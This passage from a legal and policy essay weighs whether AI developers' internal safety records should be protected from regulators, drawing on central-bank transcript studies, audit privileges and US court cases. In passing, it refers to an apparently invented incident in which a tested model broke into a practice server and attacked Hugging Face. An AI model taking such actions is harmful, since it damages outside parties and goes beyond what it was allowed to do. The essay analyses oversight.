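Suppose a review shielded from outsiders finds a particular hazard with probability 0.9. If it finds the hazard, the firm fixes it with probability 0.6. The chance of a fix is therefore 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

Now suppose that a regulator can read the review. Reviewers are more guarded, so the review finds the hazard with probability *p*. The firm again fixes 60 per cent of the hazards it finds. The regulator secures a fix for half of the remaining 40 per cent, which raises the total to 80 per cent, so the chance of a fix is 0.8*p*.

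The shield does better only if 0.8*p* is less than 0.54, so *p* must be below 0.675. Openness would have to keep the review from finding more than a quarter of the hazards that the private review would have found.

This result depends heavily on the firm and the regulator:

| Scenario | Share of found hazards the firm fixes | Share of the rest the regulator gets fixed | Shield wins if *p* is below | Loss of detection needed |
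|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 60% | 50% | 0.675 | 25% |
| Diligent firm | 90% | 50% | 0.853 | 5% |
| Careless firm | 30% | 50% | 0.415 | 54% |
| Ineffective regulator | 60% | 10% | 0.844 | 6% |

Protecting reviews from a regulator is easiest to justify when a firm fixes nearly everything it finds, because the regulator has little to add. But a regulator that cannot read the firm's reviews will have trouble telling a diligent firm from a careless one. The final row also shows why developers could reasonably object to access by some agencies. If officials lack the expertise to understand a safety record, or take years to act on it, even a small loss of candour could outweigh their contribution.

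In the model, fear hides all hazards equally, which is unlikely. Suppose there are 100 hazards. The private review finds 90, and the firm fixes 54 and ignores 36. An open review misses 20 of those 90. If the firm would have ignored all 20 anyway, it still fixes 54, and the regulator gets it to fix half of the 16 ignored hazards that the review found, for a total of 62. If the firm would have fixed all 20, it fixes only 34, and the regulator gets it to fix half of the 36 it ignores. The total is then 52, slightly fewer than the 54 fixed under the shield.

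Which case is more realistic depends on what reviewers are afraid to write. Reviewers who fear creating evidence that managers ignored a warning will mostly leave out problems that managers tend to ignore. Those who fear looking incompetent may leave out tentative suspicions, including some that colleagues would have investigated.

The model also omits several effects of outside access:

- Managers may fix more hazards if they know that a regulator can see what they left undone. If the firm's own rate rose from 60 to 70 per cent, the threshold for *p* would fall to about 0.635.
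- Reviewers may prepare more carefully for an outside reader, so *p* could even exceed 0.9.
- A regulator can warn other developers about the same flaw.
- Officials may misread a record and demand a useless or harmful change.
- Hazards differ in severity, and one missed catastrophe could outweigh many small fixes.

### Central bankers who learned that their words would become public

The best-known evidence on candour comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates in the United States. Staff had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help them write minutes, and members believed the tapes were erased afterwards. In October 1993, when the committee was under pressure from Congress, members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year lag, and later extended the policy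 to future meetings.

The committee's chair, Alan Greenspan, had told Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could test his prediction because they had transcripts of meetings from before and after members learned that outsiders would read them.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) studied meetings from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan usually proposed an interest rate and then asked the others for their views. Meade and Stasavage recorded whether each member disagreed aloud, and compared the results before and after the 1993 discovery. In a summary of the work, they report that members were less likely to challenge Greenspan after 1993, even after allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. Members' formal votes, which had always been public, did not change.

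That contrast supports the candour argument, because behaviour changed only where secrecy had ended. But open disagreement was already fairly uncommon. Meade (2005) examined 1,205 statements of preference from the same years. Non-voting members disagreed about the rate in 19.3 per cent of their 477 statements, and voting members in 11.8 per cent of their 728.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to analyse the language of the transcripts. They focused on the 19 members who were serving when the news broke, with about 900 observations from 1989 to 1997, each covering one member at one meeting. They separated the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare, from the debate on interest rates, in which members have to react to Greenspan and each other.

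In the debate on interest rates, members spoke at greater length after 1993 but made fewer statements and asked fewer questions. Hansen and colleagues warn that this simple comparison could mislead, because economic conditions changed during those years and the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which might have removed some short interruptions.

They therefore also compared newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings, so that anything affecting the whole committee would cancel out. Newer members had more reason to worry about their reputations, so publication should have affected them more. The table gives both sets of results for the interest-rate debate, as percentages of the average before the change.

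| Measure | Average change after 1993 | Additional change for a member with 20 years' less experience |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +30% | No clear difference |
| Statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers cited | +45% | +78% |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | No clear change | +3.5% |

The newer members also covered a narrower range of topics in this debate. They seem to have replaced some of the back-and-forth with longer speeches, roughly as Greenspan had predicted.

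In the discussion of the economy, though, the newer members cited more data and raised a wider range of topics than before, relative to their experienced colleagues. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as a discipline effect, in which people prepare better because outsiders will judge their work. They also measured whose topics other members then discussed. Newer members became more influential after 1993, especially over Greenspan, which suggests that their contributions had become more informative. The researchers conclude that better preparation probably helped at least as much as conformity hurt.

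Some of these results are weaker than others. When the researchers repeated the test with a false date, October 1990, they found an effect of similar size on newer members' use of numbers when discussing the economy, though it was not statistically significant. The increase in conformity was small, and the researchers found no significant difference between newer and experienced members when they used Meade and Stasavage's original record of who disagreed.

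No figure in either study can be used as *p* in the model. A member who asks half as many questions does not necessarily miss half the problems, and neither study measured whether the committee set interest rates better or worse after 1993.

The difference between prepared and spontaneous discussion still helps in thinking about a developer's launch file. The evaluation report resembles the prepared part of an FOMC meeting, so developers might write it more thoroughly if outsiders could read it. The safety committee's discussion is more like the debate on interest rates, in which newer members asked fewer questions, so a junior tester would be the committee member most likely to fall silent.

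### A regulator is a different reader from the public

The central bankers were worried about publication. Hansen and colleagues expected publicity to affect them mainly through their careers, because future employers, financial markets and politicians would eventually be able to judge their expertise. An official who reads a developer's minutes under a duty of confidentiality poses much less of a threat to careers. A committee member's future employer would not see her clumsy question unless the minutes leaked or became evidence in court.

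A regulator can frighten people in other ways, since it can seek penalties and may issue a subpoena within weeks of a decision, whereas the FOMC's transcripts stayed private for five years. The transcript studies could therefore overstate or understate the chilling effect of a regulator's access.

Central bankers were protecting their own reputations. At an AI company, the pressure would probably also come from managers and lawyers, who have the strongest reason to control what employees write when the company fears a fine. A rule against punishing staff who record concerns might then protect candour better than a rule that keeps the records from officials. But regulators can also put individuals at risk, as with Alabama's request for the names of concerned OpenAI employees.

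Immunity from regulators alone would also leave much of the fear in place. After *Dowling*, a private litigant can usually obtain routine safety minutes if they are relevant to the case. The fifth committee member would still worry that the injured company's lawyers might read her words aloud in court. A privilege that bound litigants but left regulators' access intact would remove one of the more serious threats to candour, and it would weaken oversight much less than immunity from regulators would.

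### Environmental audits and hospital reviews

Environmental audits are a closer comparison because companies feared what regulators would do with the results. In 1993 Oregon made companies' voluntary environmental audits privileged, and more than 20 states later passed laws to encourage such audits. Some laws created a privilege, some reduced or removed penalties for violations that companies found and reported themselves, and many did both. Supporters argued that companies would not look hard for violations if their reports could be used to prosecute them.

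The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the privileges. It argued that they encouraged secrecy, would make the law harder to enforce, and would cause lawsuits over which documents they covered. It also pressured states by questioning whether those with broad protections could still run federal environmental programmes.

In 1995 the EPA offered companies a different incentive. It would normally waive the punitive part of the fine if a company found a violation through an audit, reported it promptly and corrected it. The EPA also said it would not request audit reports to start an investigation, though it could still seek them if it had independent reason to suspect a violation. Like aviation reporting programmes, the policy addressed the fear of punishment while preserving the regulator's right to the evidence.

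In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed industrial facilities and found that the state laws had no clear effect on whether the facilities conducted audits. This is some evidence against the claim that companies need secrecy to examine themselves, but the survey relied on what facilities reported and did not measure how frankly the auditors wrote.

*Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations under the EPA's policy if they had recently faced an inspection or another enforcement measure, and if the law gave them immunity from prosecution for what they reported. Inspectors may have targeted facilities with more violations to report, which would explain part of the link with inspections. Still, the results suggest that companies respond to outside pressure combined with protection from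 punishment. The study does not show whether anyone softened an internal report.

Hospitals have had strong protection for much longer. By the late 1980s at least 46 states had laws protecting the work of medical review committees, and a federal patient safety law later added more protection. Susan Scheutzow's *State Medical Peer Review* (1999) compared these state laws with how many disciplinary actions hospitals reported to a national database. She found no sign that stronger privilege or immunity led to more reports. But discipline is an imperfect measure of candour, because a frank meeting might solve a problem without anyone disciplining a doctor.

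### Evidence about AI developers

None of these studies observed an AI developer. Research on developers' safety records has so far relied on comparisons with other industries. In *Catastrophic Liability*, for example, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) use nuclear power, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough safety documentation benefits responsible developers. They cite work with judges, lawyers and insurers suggesting that good records of how a nuclear operator manages risk can reduce its exposure to liability and make insurance easier to get.

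Developers who believed this would have a reason to write more in records that outsiders might read, but only a company whose records show that it behaved well would benefit. The invented developer's minutes show that it released a model after hearing a warning, and no insurer would reward it for that.

Kierans and colleagues also cite research finding that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear industry formally complied with rules but had a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Developers could argue from this that outside oversight tends to produce tidy paperwork. A regulator could reply that keeping records private would not by itself make an organisation with that habit face unwelcome facts.

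The

 candour argument is also stronger for some of a developer's records than for others. It hardly applies to the raw test logs, because software writes them, so nobody can soften an entry out of fear. It is strongest for the committee's discussion and the engineers' criticism of their own work in the post-incident review, because people choose how much to say there.

Researchers could test the argument once the Illinois audits begin in 2028. They could compare the same committee's minutes from before and after that date, counting the hazards members raised, the objections they recorded and the fixes that followed. An auditor is not a regulator, and other changes in the industry would complicate the comparison, but it would address the question more directly than any evidence from central banking.

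The researcher would need the developer's permission to read the minutes, so developers largely control whether anyone can produce this evidence. Courts generally expect an organisation claiming a self-critical analysis privilege to show that it meets the conditions, including that disclosure would reduce the flow of information. A developer that made the claim without such evidence would be asking the judge to accept a prediction about its own staff.

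## The comparison with universities, churches and the press

The candour argument depends on a prediction that regulators' access will change what employees write. A developer that claims institutional autonomy can argue that officials should stay out of certain decisions even if access wouldn't change the minutes, because people who expect an official to judge a decision start making the decision the official wants.

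Universities, churches and news organisations have made versions of this argument in American courts. Judges have usually stopped officials from making these institutions' decisions for them, but have been much less willing to let the institutions withhold evidence of how they decided.

### Why courts leave some institutions to govern themselves

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, the press and religion. Courts often apply the same free-speech rules to every speaker, whether a university or a manufacturer. In *First Amendment Institutions* (2013), the law professor Paul Horwitz argues that this is a mistake. Public debate depends heavily on universities, churches, libraries and the press, and over a long time they have developed their own rules for doing their work well. For example, scholars review each other's research, and editors check reporters' sources.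 Horwitz wants judges to treat these institutions as largely self-governing and to defer to their decisions within their own fields.

The argument for such deference is roughly that an institution does valuable work that takes specialist judgement, while outsiders with power over it lack that judgement and apply some other standard, such as political popularity or legal caution. Staff anticipate this and change their decisions to suit the outsiders. Over many decisions, the argument goes, this does more harm than the mistakes that outsiders would have corrected. Parliaments and courts rely on similar reasoning, but they are branches of government, so universities, churches and the press are closer comparisons for a private company.

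A frontier developer could make a serious version of this argument. Its safety committee has to judge a new technology on incomplete evidence. An official who reads the minutes after the invented break-in will see one accurate warning, but may not see dozens of earlier ones that came to nothing. If the official punishes the company for ignoring the accurate warning, the committee may start delaying every release to which anyone objects. Testers may also concentrate on evaluations that officials recognise, even when an unfamiliar one would be more likely to find something new. This could happen even if everyone kept speaking frankly.

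The weakest step in the argument is the inference that an official who reads a record thereby controls the decision. An official can read the minutes and still leave the judgement to the developer. To justify immunity from disclosure, the developer has to show that its autonomy requires secrecy as well as deference, and three Supreme Court cases suggest that this is hard to show.

### Tenure files at the University of Pennsylvania

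In 1985 the University of Pennsylvania denied tenure to Rosalie Tung, an associate professor at its Wharton business school. She complained of race, sex and national-origin discrimination to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work. By her account, as described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990), most of her department had recommended her. She believed the department chairman had written a negative letter after she resisted his sexual harassment. She also said she had discovered that the committee with the final say justified its decision by claiming Wharton was not interested in research related to China.

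The EEOC demanded her tenure file and those of five men who she said had been treated better by the university. The university withheld the evaluators' letters, the chairman's letter and the records of the committees' deliberations. It argued that a letter giving the committee's reasons should be enough. The agency answered that, without checking those reasons, it could not tell whether they were a pretext. If a frontier developer offered an investigator the executive's decision note in place of the safety committee's minutes, the investigator would give much the same answer.

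The university did not ask for complete immunity. It wanted a judge to find that the EEOC had a particular need for the files before the agency could see them. The Supreme Court unanimously refused even that, mainly for these reasons:

- In 1972 Congress had extended the discrimination law to universities, despite objections that this would interfere with decisions about staff, and had not created a privilege for peer review.
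- If proof of discrimination existed, it was likely to be in the peer review files.
- An extra test would let an uncooperative employer delay an investigation.
- Writers, publishers, musicians and lawyers could claim the same privilege, and the Court saw "no limiting principle" in the university's argument.

The university also claimed academic freedom under the First Amendment. The Court replied that its earlier academic-freedom cases involved governments that tried to control what universities taught or whom they hired. Apart from the ban on discrimination, the EEOC was not imposing its own standards for a good professor. The university's claim also depended on a long chain of effects, in which disclosure would weaken confidentiality, then peer review, and then the tenure system the university used to choose its teachers. The Court noted that universities have to pay taxes even though taxes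 also make it harder to hire professors.

The Court was not convinced that evaluators would become less frank, and suggested that some would support their opinions with specific examples. This is plausible, and researchers later found a similar effect among central bankers, who prepared better. But the only research the Court cited on the point was an unpublished dissertation about peer review systems without confidentiality.

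The university kept much of its autonomy. The Court repeated that judges should respect genuinely academic decisions, so the university could still decide by its own standards who deserved tenure. Congress had made it a crime for EEOC staff to publish what they obtained before legal proceedings began, although they could show it to the person who had complained. The Court left open whether the university could redact the files before handing them over, which might have allowed it to protect evaluators' names.

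This case is the closest precedent for a developer that resists a subpoena for its minutes. A regulator made a valid demand for deliberative material from an institution with a much older claim to autonomy than any AI developer has. A developer could point out that Congress had specifically considered universities, whereas no federal law deals with AI developers' deliberations. But the Court treated access to relevant evidence as the default and left exceptions to Congress, so the lack of a federal law would not help the developer much.

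### Control of a Russian Orthodox cathedral

Churches have won much stronger protection, but for a different kind of claim. After the Russian Revolution, many Russian Orthodox parishes in North America broke with the church authorities in Moscow, whom they suspected of being under Soviet control. Both sides claimed St. Nicholas Cathedral in New York. The state legislature then passed a law transferring control of New York's Russian Orthodox churches to the American side.

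In *Kedroff v. St. Nicholas Cathedral* (1952), the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that interfered with a church hierarchy's choice of the archbishop entitled to use the cathedral. The Court held that religious freedom allows churches to decide matters of church government, as well as faith, without state interference. Courts later used the same principle to develop the ministerial exception, which lets churches choose their clergy without regard to most employment discrimination law.

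In *Kedroff*, New York had taken a decision away from the church, and the dispute did not involve access to the church's internal records. The case would therefore be more useful to a developer resisting a government's attempt to replace its safety committee than to one resisting a subpoena, even if the developer could somehow claim a church's constitutional status.

Courts have granted some requests for churches' internal records and refused others. In *Society of Jesus of New England v. Commonwealth* (2004), the highest court in Massachusetts let prosecutors obtain the Jesuits' personnel file on a priest accused of sexual assault. But in *Whole Woman's Health v. Smith* (2018), a federal appeals court refused to give abortion providers access to Catholic bishops' internal emails. The providers were challenging a Texas law on the disposal of foetal remains. The judges had serious constitutional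 concerns about exposing a church's deliberations, but based their decision on the ordinary rule against unduly burdensome subpoenas.

The Texas case partly supports the autonomy argument, because the judges linked a church's freedom to govern itself with its ability to deliberate in private. But the bishops were not a party to the lawsuit, and their emails had little bearing on whether the law was valid. By contrast, a developer's minutes would be central to an investigation of its own release decision.

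### A television producer's private thoughts

The U.S. Supreme Court considered press freedom in *Herbert v. Lando* (1979). Anthony Herbert, an Army officer who had accused fellow officers of covering up atrocities in Vietnam, sued for libel after the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report that cast doubt on his story. As a public figure, he had to prove that the programme's makers knew the report was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

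His lawyers therefore wanted to know what the producer, Barry Lando, had thought while making it. Lando refused to answer some of their questions about his opinions and conclusions. The trial judge ordered him to answer, saying that a privilege would create barriers "behind which malicious publication may go undetected and unpunished", a phrase the U.S. Supreme Court later quoted. A divided appeals court sided with Lando, reasoning that editors need freedom to think through a story without having to explain themselves in court.

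Six of the nine justices sided with Herbert. The law required him to prove Lando's state of mind, so it would have made little sense to bar him from asking about it. CBS also complained about the cost and burden of answering such questions. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that only complete immunity from liability would solve that problem, and relied on trial judges to prevent abusive demands. Soon after the decision, an analysis in the New York Law Journal interpreted it more narrowly, as a ruling that an editorial privilege could not be absolute.

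Herbert eventually lost his libel case, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Herbert v. Lando* records, so having to answer questions about his decisions did not make Lando liable for them. This outcome is relevant when a developer argues that an official who reads its minutes will inevitably punish it for a reasonable mistake.

The decision also applies fairly directly to the good-faith exemption in the state AI laws. A developer that relied on the exemption while hiding what its managers believed would be in much the same position as Lando.

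### Four tests for AI developers

The comparison with AI developers depends on whether outsiders have the expertise to judge the work, whether the work serves a constitutional value, who suffers from a bad decision and whether the institution profits from it.

| | University | Church | Press | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do outsiders lack the expertise? | Officials often do, but scholars elsewhere do not | Yes, on questions of doctrine | Usually not | Many officials do, but some independent evaluators do not |
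| Does the work serve a constitutional value? | Yes, academic freedom | Yes, freedom of religion | Yes, freedom of the press | Possibly, for what a model says, but much less for its hacking ability |
| Who suffers from a bad decision? | Rejected candidates and students | Mainly members, but sometimes victims of crime | People whom a false report defames | Often strangers |
| Does the institution profit from the decision? | Usually not | Usually not | Often | Usually |

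The developer's best argument is that outsiders lack the expertise to judge its decisions, but that argument has limits. A judge has no secular standard for deciding who is a true archbishop, but anyone with the right training can check whether a model broke into a practice server in 31 of 4,000 trials. The three investigators from METR and Redwood reconstructed much of the Hugging Face attack in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had the expertise and mostly needed access. A developer that refuses access because outsiders don't understand its systems makes it harder for them to learn.

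Some safety decisions are matters of judgement. Two experts could study the same test results and disagree about whether a three-week delay was worthwhile. This is a good reason for a regulator to defer to careful decisions and to be slow to penalise them in hindsight when they go wrong. But the regulator has to see the record to know whether a decision was careful.

The constitutional argument depends on what the developer was deciding. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that a social media company can express itself by choosing which posts to display, as an editor does. A developer could make a similar argument about training a model to discuss abortion or immigration in a particular way. If an attorney general demanded the minutes of the meeting where this was decided because he disliked the model's political slant, the developer would have a strong free-speech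 objection.

The invented committee was discussing a prompt that helps people break into computer networks. US courts have accepted that software can be speech, but in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) a federal appeals court also let the government regulate what software does. A decision to release a model with a known security flaw looks more like a product safety decision than an editorial one.

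Harm to outsiders counts most heavily against the developer. People who join a church accept its government to some extent and can leave, whereas Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's testing. Tung and Herbert each said that an institution had wronged them, and each needed its internal records to prove it. The order to hand over the Jesuits' file fits the same pattern. Courts seem most reluctant to protect internal deliberations when someone else bears the harm and the evidence is inside the institution, though three cases decided under different laws cannot establish a general rule.

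An institution run for profit can still claim autonomy, since CBS was a commercial company and had full press freedom. The profit motive matters more for Horwitz's reasoning, which depends on institutions having norms that restrain their self-interest. A tenure committee gains little by rejecting a good scholar, but a chief executive who overrules a request for delay may gain customers and may also be able to rewrite the rules. OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. A developer would have a better claim to deference if its safety committee could block a launch under rules that managers could not easily change. But outsiders would need access to the developer's records to check that the committee worked as described.

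### What ordinary companies can refuse

A developer that cannot claim the status of a church or newspaper is in the same position as other companies, which have few protections against inspection. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), for example, a federal grand jury demanded the records of two companies from Randy Braswell, their president and sole shareholder. He argued unsuccessfully that handing them over would incriminate him personally.

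The Supreme Court ruled against Braswell by five votes to four. A company has no constitutional right against self-incrimination, and Braswell held the records on behalf of his companies, so he could not use his own right to withhold them. The majority also feared that a different rule would seriously hamper prosecutions of white-collar crime. The Court made one concession to Braswell: prosecutors could not tell a jury that he had personally produced the records, though they could still use their contents.

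The chief executive in the invented case would therefore have to hand over the decision note even if it was evidence of a crime. The executive could refuse to answer questions if the answers might be personally incriminating, but the company would still have to produce its documents.

The reasoning behind the rule goes back to *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), in which the Supreme Court observed that the state creates corporations and may investigate how they use the powers it grants them. Churches claim almost the opposite, that their authority does not come from the state. This contrast does not fully explain why courts treat the two differently, because many churches and universities are corporations too, and later cases applied the rule to unions and small partnerships. Courts protect a church's decisions because of what the church does, whatever its legal form.

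Courts do defer to companies under the business judgment rule. In Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the honest belief that their decision would benefit the company. Shareholders who sue have to overcome this presumption, and showing that the decision turned out badly is not enough. Like the autonomy argument, the rule reflects a concern that judges lack relevant expertise and that hindsight makes reasonable risks look foolish.

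But the rule does not stop shareholders from inspecting records. Delaware gives shareholders with a proper purpose the right to see certain company documents, including board minutes, though it narrowed this right in 2025. A shareholder of the ice cream maker Blue Bell used the right after the company's contaminated products killed three people. The records indicated that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholder's lawsuit go ahead.

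A shareholder might not be able to get the hypothetical safety committee's minutes this way, because its members are not the board. A regulator does not need the shareholder's right, and the business judgment rule does not limit a regulator's power to enforce safety laws. The rule is still a useful model for developers that fear second-guessing, because it protects honest decisions while letting outsiders examine whether they were honest.

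### Free-speech challenges to disclosure laws

Companies have had more success arguing that a disclosure law forces them to speak. California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other categories of content. X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued, and the Ninth Circuit held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that these parts of the law probably violated the First Amendment.

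The result depended on the kind of speech involved. Governments can fairly freely require factual, uncontroversial statements in commercial speech, such as a warning on a product. Other compelled speech usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the government must have a compelling reason and pursue it in a narrowly tailored way. The Ninth Circuit accepted that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech, but held that its "opinions about and reasons for those policies" were not. California could have required less, such as disclosure of whether a platform moderated certain categories of content, without the platform having to define them.

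Critics of the law also objected that it threatened platforms' editorial autonomy. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), a blog post by the law professor Eric Goldman, treats AB 587 as compelled editorial transparency. A commentary from the think tank AEI quotes his earlier warning that platforms would make publication decisions to please the officials watching them. X Corp. likewise argued that the law interfered with its editorial judgement, but the court did not decide that point because X had already won on other grounds.

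A subpoena for a safety committee's minutes would require a developer to hand over documents that already exist, while AB 587 made companies compose new statements about politically contested subjects for a public report. A developer could say that the minutes also contain opinions and reasons, but so did the University of Pennsylvania's tenure files, which the Supreme Court ordered the university to produce.

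The Ninth Circuit's more recent ruling in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on 9 November 2026, may be more useful to developers that want to challenge routine filings. The case concerned two California climate laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let the state require large companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. But it held that the state probably could not make companies publish assessments of their financial risk from climate change, because these called for predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

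California's SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. These assessments also involve predictions, so a developer might argue that the climate ruling covers the summaries. The state could answer that a developer is describing the dangers of its own product, under a framework it wrote, and that buyers have an obvious interest in the information. The climate ruling is preliminary and came from a divided panel. The National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) notes that either side could ask the full court to rehear the case or petition the Supreme Court.

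### xAI's lawsuit over training data

The most direct free-speech challenge by a frontier developer is xAI's lawsuit over California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must address 12 topics, including the sources of the data, whether it contains personal information and when the developer collected it. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on 29 December 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the company claimed the law took its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compelled speech in violation of the First.

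Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces part of his reasoning. He considered the summaries to be commercial speech because they help people choose between competing models. xAI had complained that the state was trying to influence its models' views by targeting their training data, but he found nothing in the law's wording to support this.

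He also found the trade-secret claim too general, because xAI had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors' in ways that deserved protection. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had published their summaries without suing. That makes it harder for xAI to argue that no developer could comply without revealing trade secrets, though xAI's own data might still be unusual.

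xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

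Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad victory for xAI could undermine transparency laws beyond the one on training data, including future ones. Not all free-speech advocates support the company. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argued that the public needs more information about how developers build these systems.

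Even a complete victory for xAI would not necessarily let a developer refuse a subpoena, because AB 2013 requires publication, whereas a regulator can keep subpoenaed records confidential. But confidential disclosure can still raise free-speech problems. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made charities give California's attorney general the names of their major donors, even though the state was supposed to keep the names private. The Court objected that the state collected sensitive information from every charity and rarely used it, when it could have subpoenaed records from particular charities. A developer could cite the case against a demand that every AI company hand over all its minutes every month, but the case would be of little use against a subpoena for one committee's minutes after a break-in.

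A developer would have a better free-speech defence if it could show that an official was punishing it for its opinions. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's demand for records from a media watchdog, because the demand appeared to be retaliation for critical reporting. The University of Pennsylvania decision also left open objections to subpoenas issued in bad faith. This defence depends on the official's motive, so it would not give developers a general right to keep safety records private.

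### Whether any developer has claimed autonomy

No frontier developer appears to have argued publicly that regulators should stay out of its internal safety decisions because it needs autonomy to make them. Anyone making that argument has to assemble it from narrower claims. xAI has come closest, by arguing that disclosure could influence what its models say. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on intellectual property to justify redactions. Business groups supporting Meta have defended the confidentiality of lawyers' advice about research.

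Even together, these claims would not let a developer refuse to show an attorney general, in confidence, an argument between engineers about whether a model was safe to release.

To fill that gap, a developer would have to answer the Supreme Court's objection that the university's argument had no limit. Carmakers and drug companies also employ specialists whose safety decisions outsiders struggle to judge. If expertise were enough to justify secrecy, their regulators would have to stop reading internal safety records too.

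## Defining the protection by the function it serves

The University of Pennsylvania lost partly because its argument for secrecy had no obvious limit. A legislature that wanted to protect some of a developer's records could set a limit by protecting a task, such as criticising a planned release, instead of every record the institution holds. The fifth committee member's argument for delay might then qualify, but the test logs would not. An outside consultant who did the same task would get the same protection as an employee.

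Courts have worked out this distinction mainly for judges and legislators. Most of their decisions concern whether someone can sue, prosecute or overrule an official, not whether a record can stay secret. These decisions are therefore more useful for deciding where a protection should end than whether developers deserve one.

### A judge who dismissed a probation officer

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Forrester v. White* (1988) involved a probation officer, Cynthia Forrester, whom Judge Howard White hired at a county court in Illinois in 1977. He promoted her two years later, then demoted and dismissed her in 1980. She sued him for sex discrimination, and a jury awarded her $81,818.80. The trial court ordered a new trial, then ended the case by ruling that White had a judge's absolute immunity from lawsuits for damages.

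An appeals court agreed. It reasoned that a judge who feared a lawsuit might keep a probation officer he no longer trusted, and that his decisions would suffer because he relied on her reports. A developer could use this kind of argument to protect almost anything, since hiring, budgets and launch dates all affect the quality of its safety work.

The U.S. Supreme Court saw "considerable force" in the argument but rejected it because the same argument applied equally to any official who hires and fires people. White had been acting as an administrator when he dismissed Forrester. The Court held that immunity depends on the work an official is doing, whatever office the official holds, and extends only as far as that work requires.

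Deciding cases does qualify for immunity. Judges constantly disappoint people who care intensely about the result, and if those people could sue, judges might become timid in ways that are hard to detect. People who lose a case can also usually appeal, whereas a stranger harmed by an AI model cannot appeal the decision to release it.

The Court relied on a case from 1880 about a county judge who faced a criminal charge of racial discrimination in choosing jurors. The judge had no immunity, because the state could just as easily have given a private person the job of choosing them. A chief executive's approval of a launch date can be tested in a similar way, by asking whether people outside AI development do the same task. Executives at carmakers and drug companies do, and few people think this entitles them to withhold their reasons from a safety regulator.

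Immunity defined by function can still be broad. Courts have used this approach to extend judges' immunity to prosecutors and to agency officials who decide cases. In *Mireles v. Waco*, a judge allegedly approved police officers' use of excessive force to bring a lawyer to his courtroom. The Supreme Court still found him immune, because judges normally order people in the courthouse to appear before them.

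The result in *Mireles* depended on how generally the Court described the function. If it had asked whether judges normally approve excessive force, the judge would have lost. Similarly, a developer would describe its committee's function as making models safe, while a regulator might describe it as deciding when to start selling them. If a statute didn't define the function, judges would have to choose between these descriptions.

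### The Speaker's chauffeur and the necessity test

Satnam Vaid, chauffeur to the Speaker of Canada's House of Commons, complained that discrimination had forced him out of his job. The House replied that parliamentary privilege covered the management of all its employees, so human rights law did not apply. About 5,000 people worked for Parliament, according to Joyal's *The Vaid Case and the Protection of Parliamentary Employees*. Joyal, a senator, had intervened in the case to argue for a narrower privilege.

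*Privilege and the court*, in Maclean's, describes the two-step test that the Supreme Court of Canada used in *Canada (House of Commons) v. Vaid* (2005). A court first asks whether earlier law in Canada or at Westminster has clearly established the privilege and its scope. If it has, the court accepts the claim; otherwise, the legislature must prove that the privilege is necessary.

To claim privilege for an activity, a legislature must show that the activity is closely and directly connected with making laws, debating and holding the government to account. The connection must be so close that outside interference would undermine the autonomy the legislature needs to do this work with dignity and efficiency. *Parliamentary Privilege* (2017) summarises this as a rule that exemptions from the general law should be no greater than necessary.

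The House could not show that it needed control over every employee. The Supreme Court of Canada nevertheless allowed the House's appeal because Vaid should have used a separate grievance procedure for parliamentary staff, according to the official record of the case, *House of Commons, et al. v. Satnam Vaid, et al*.

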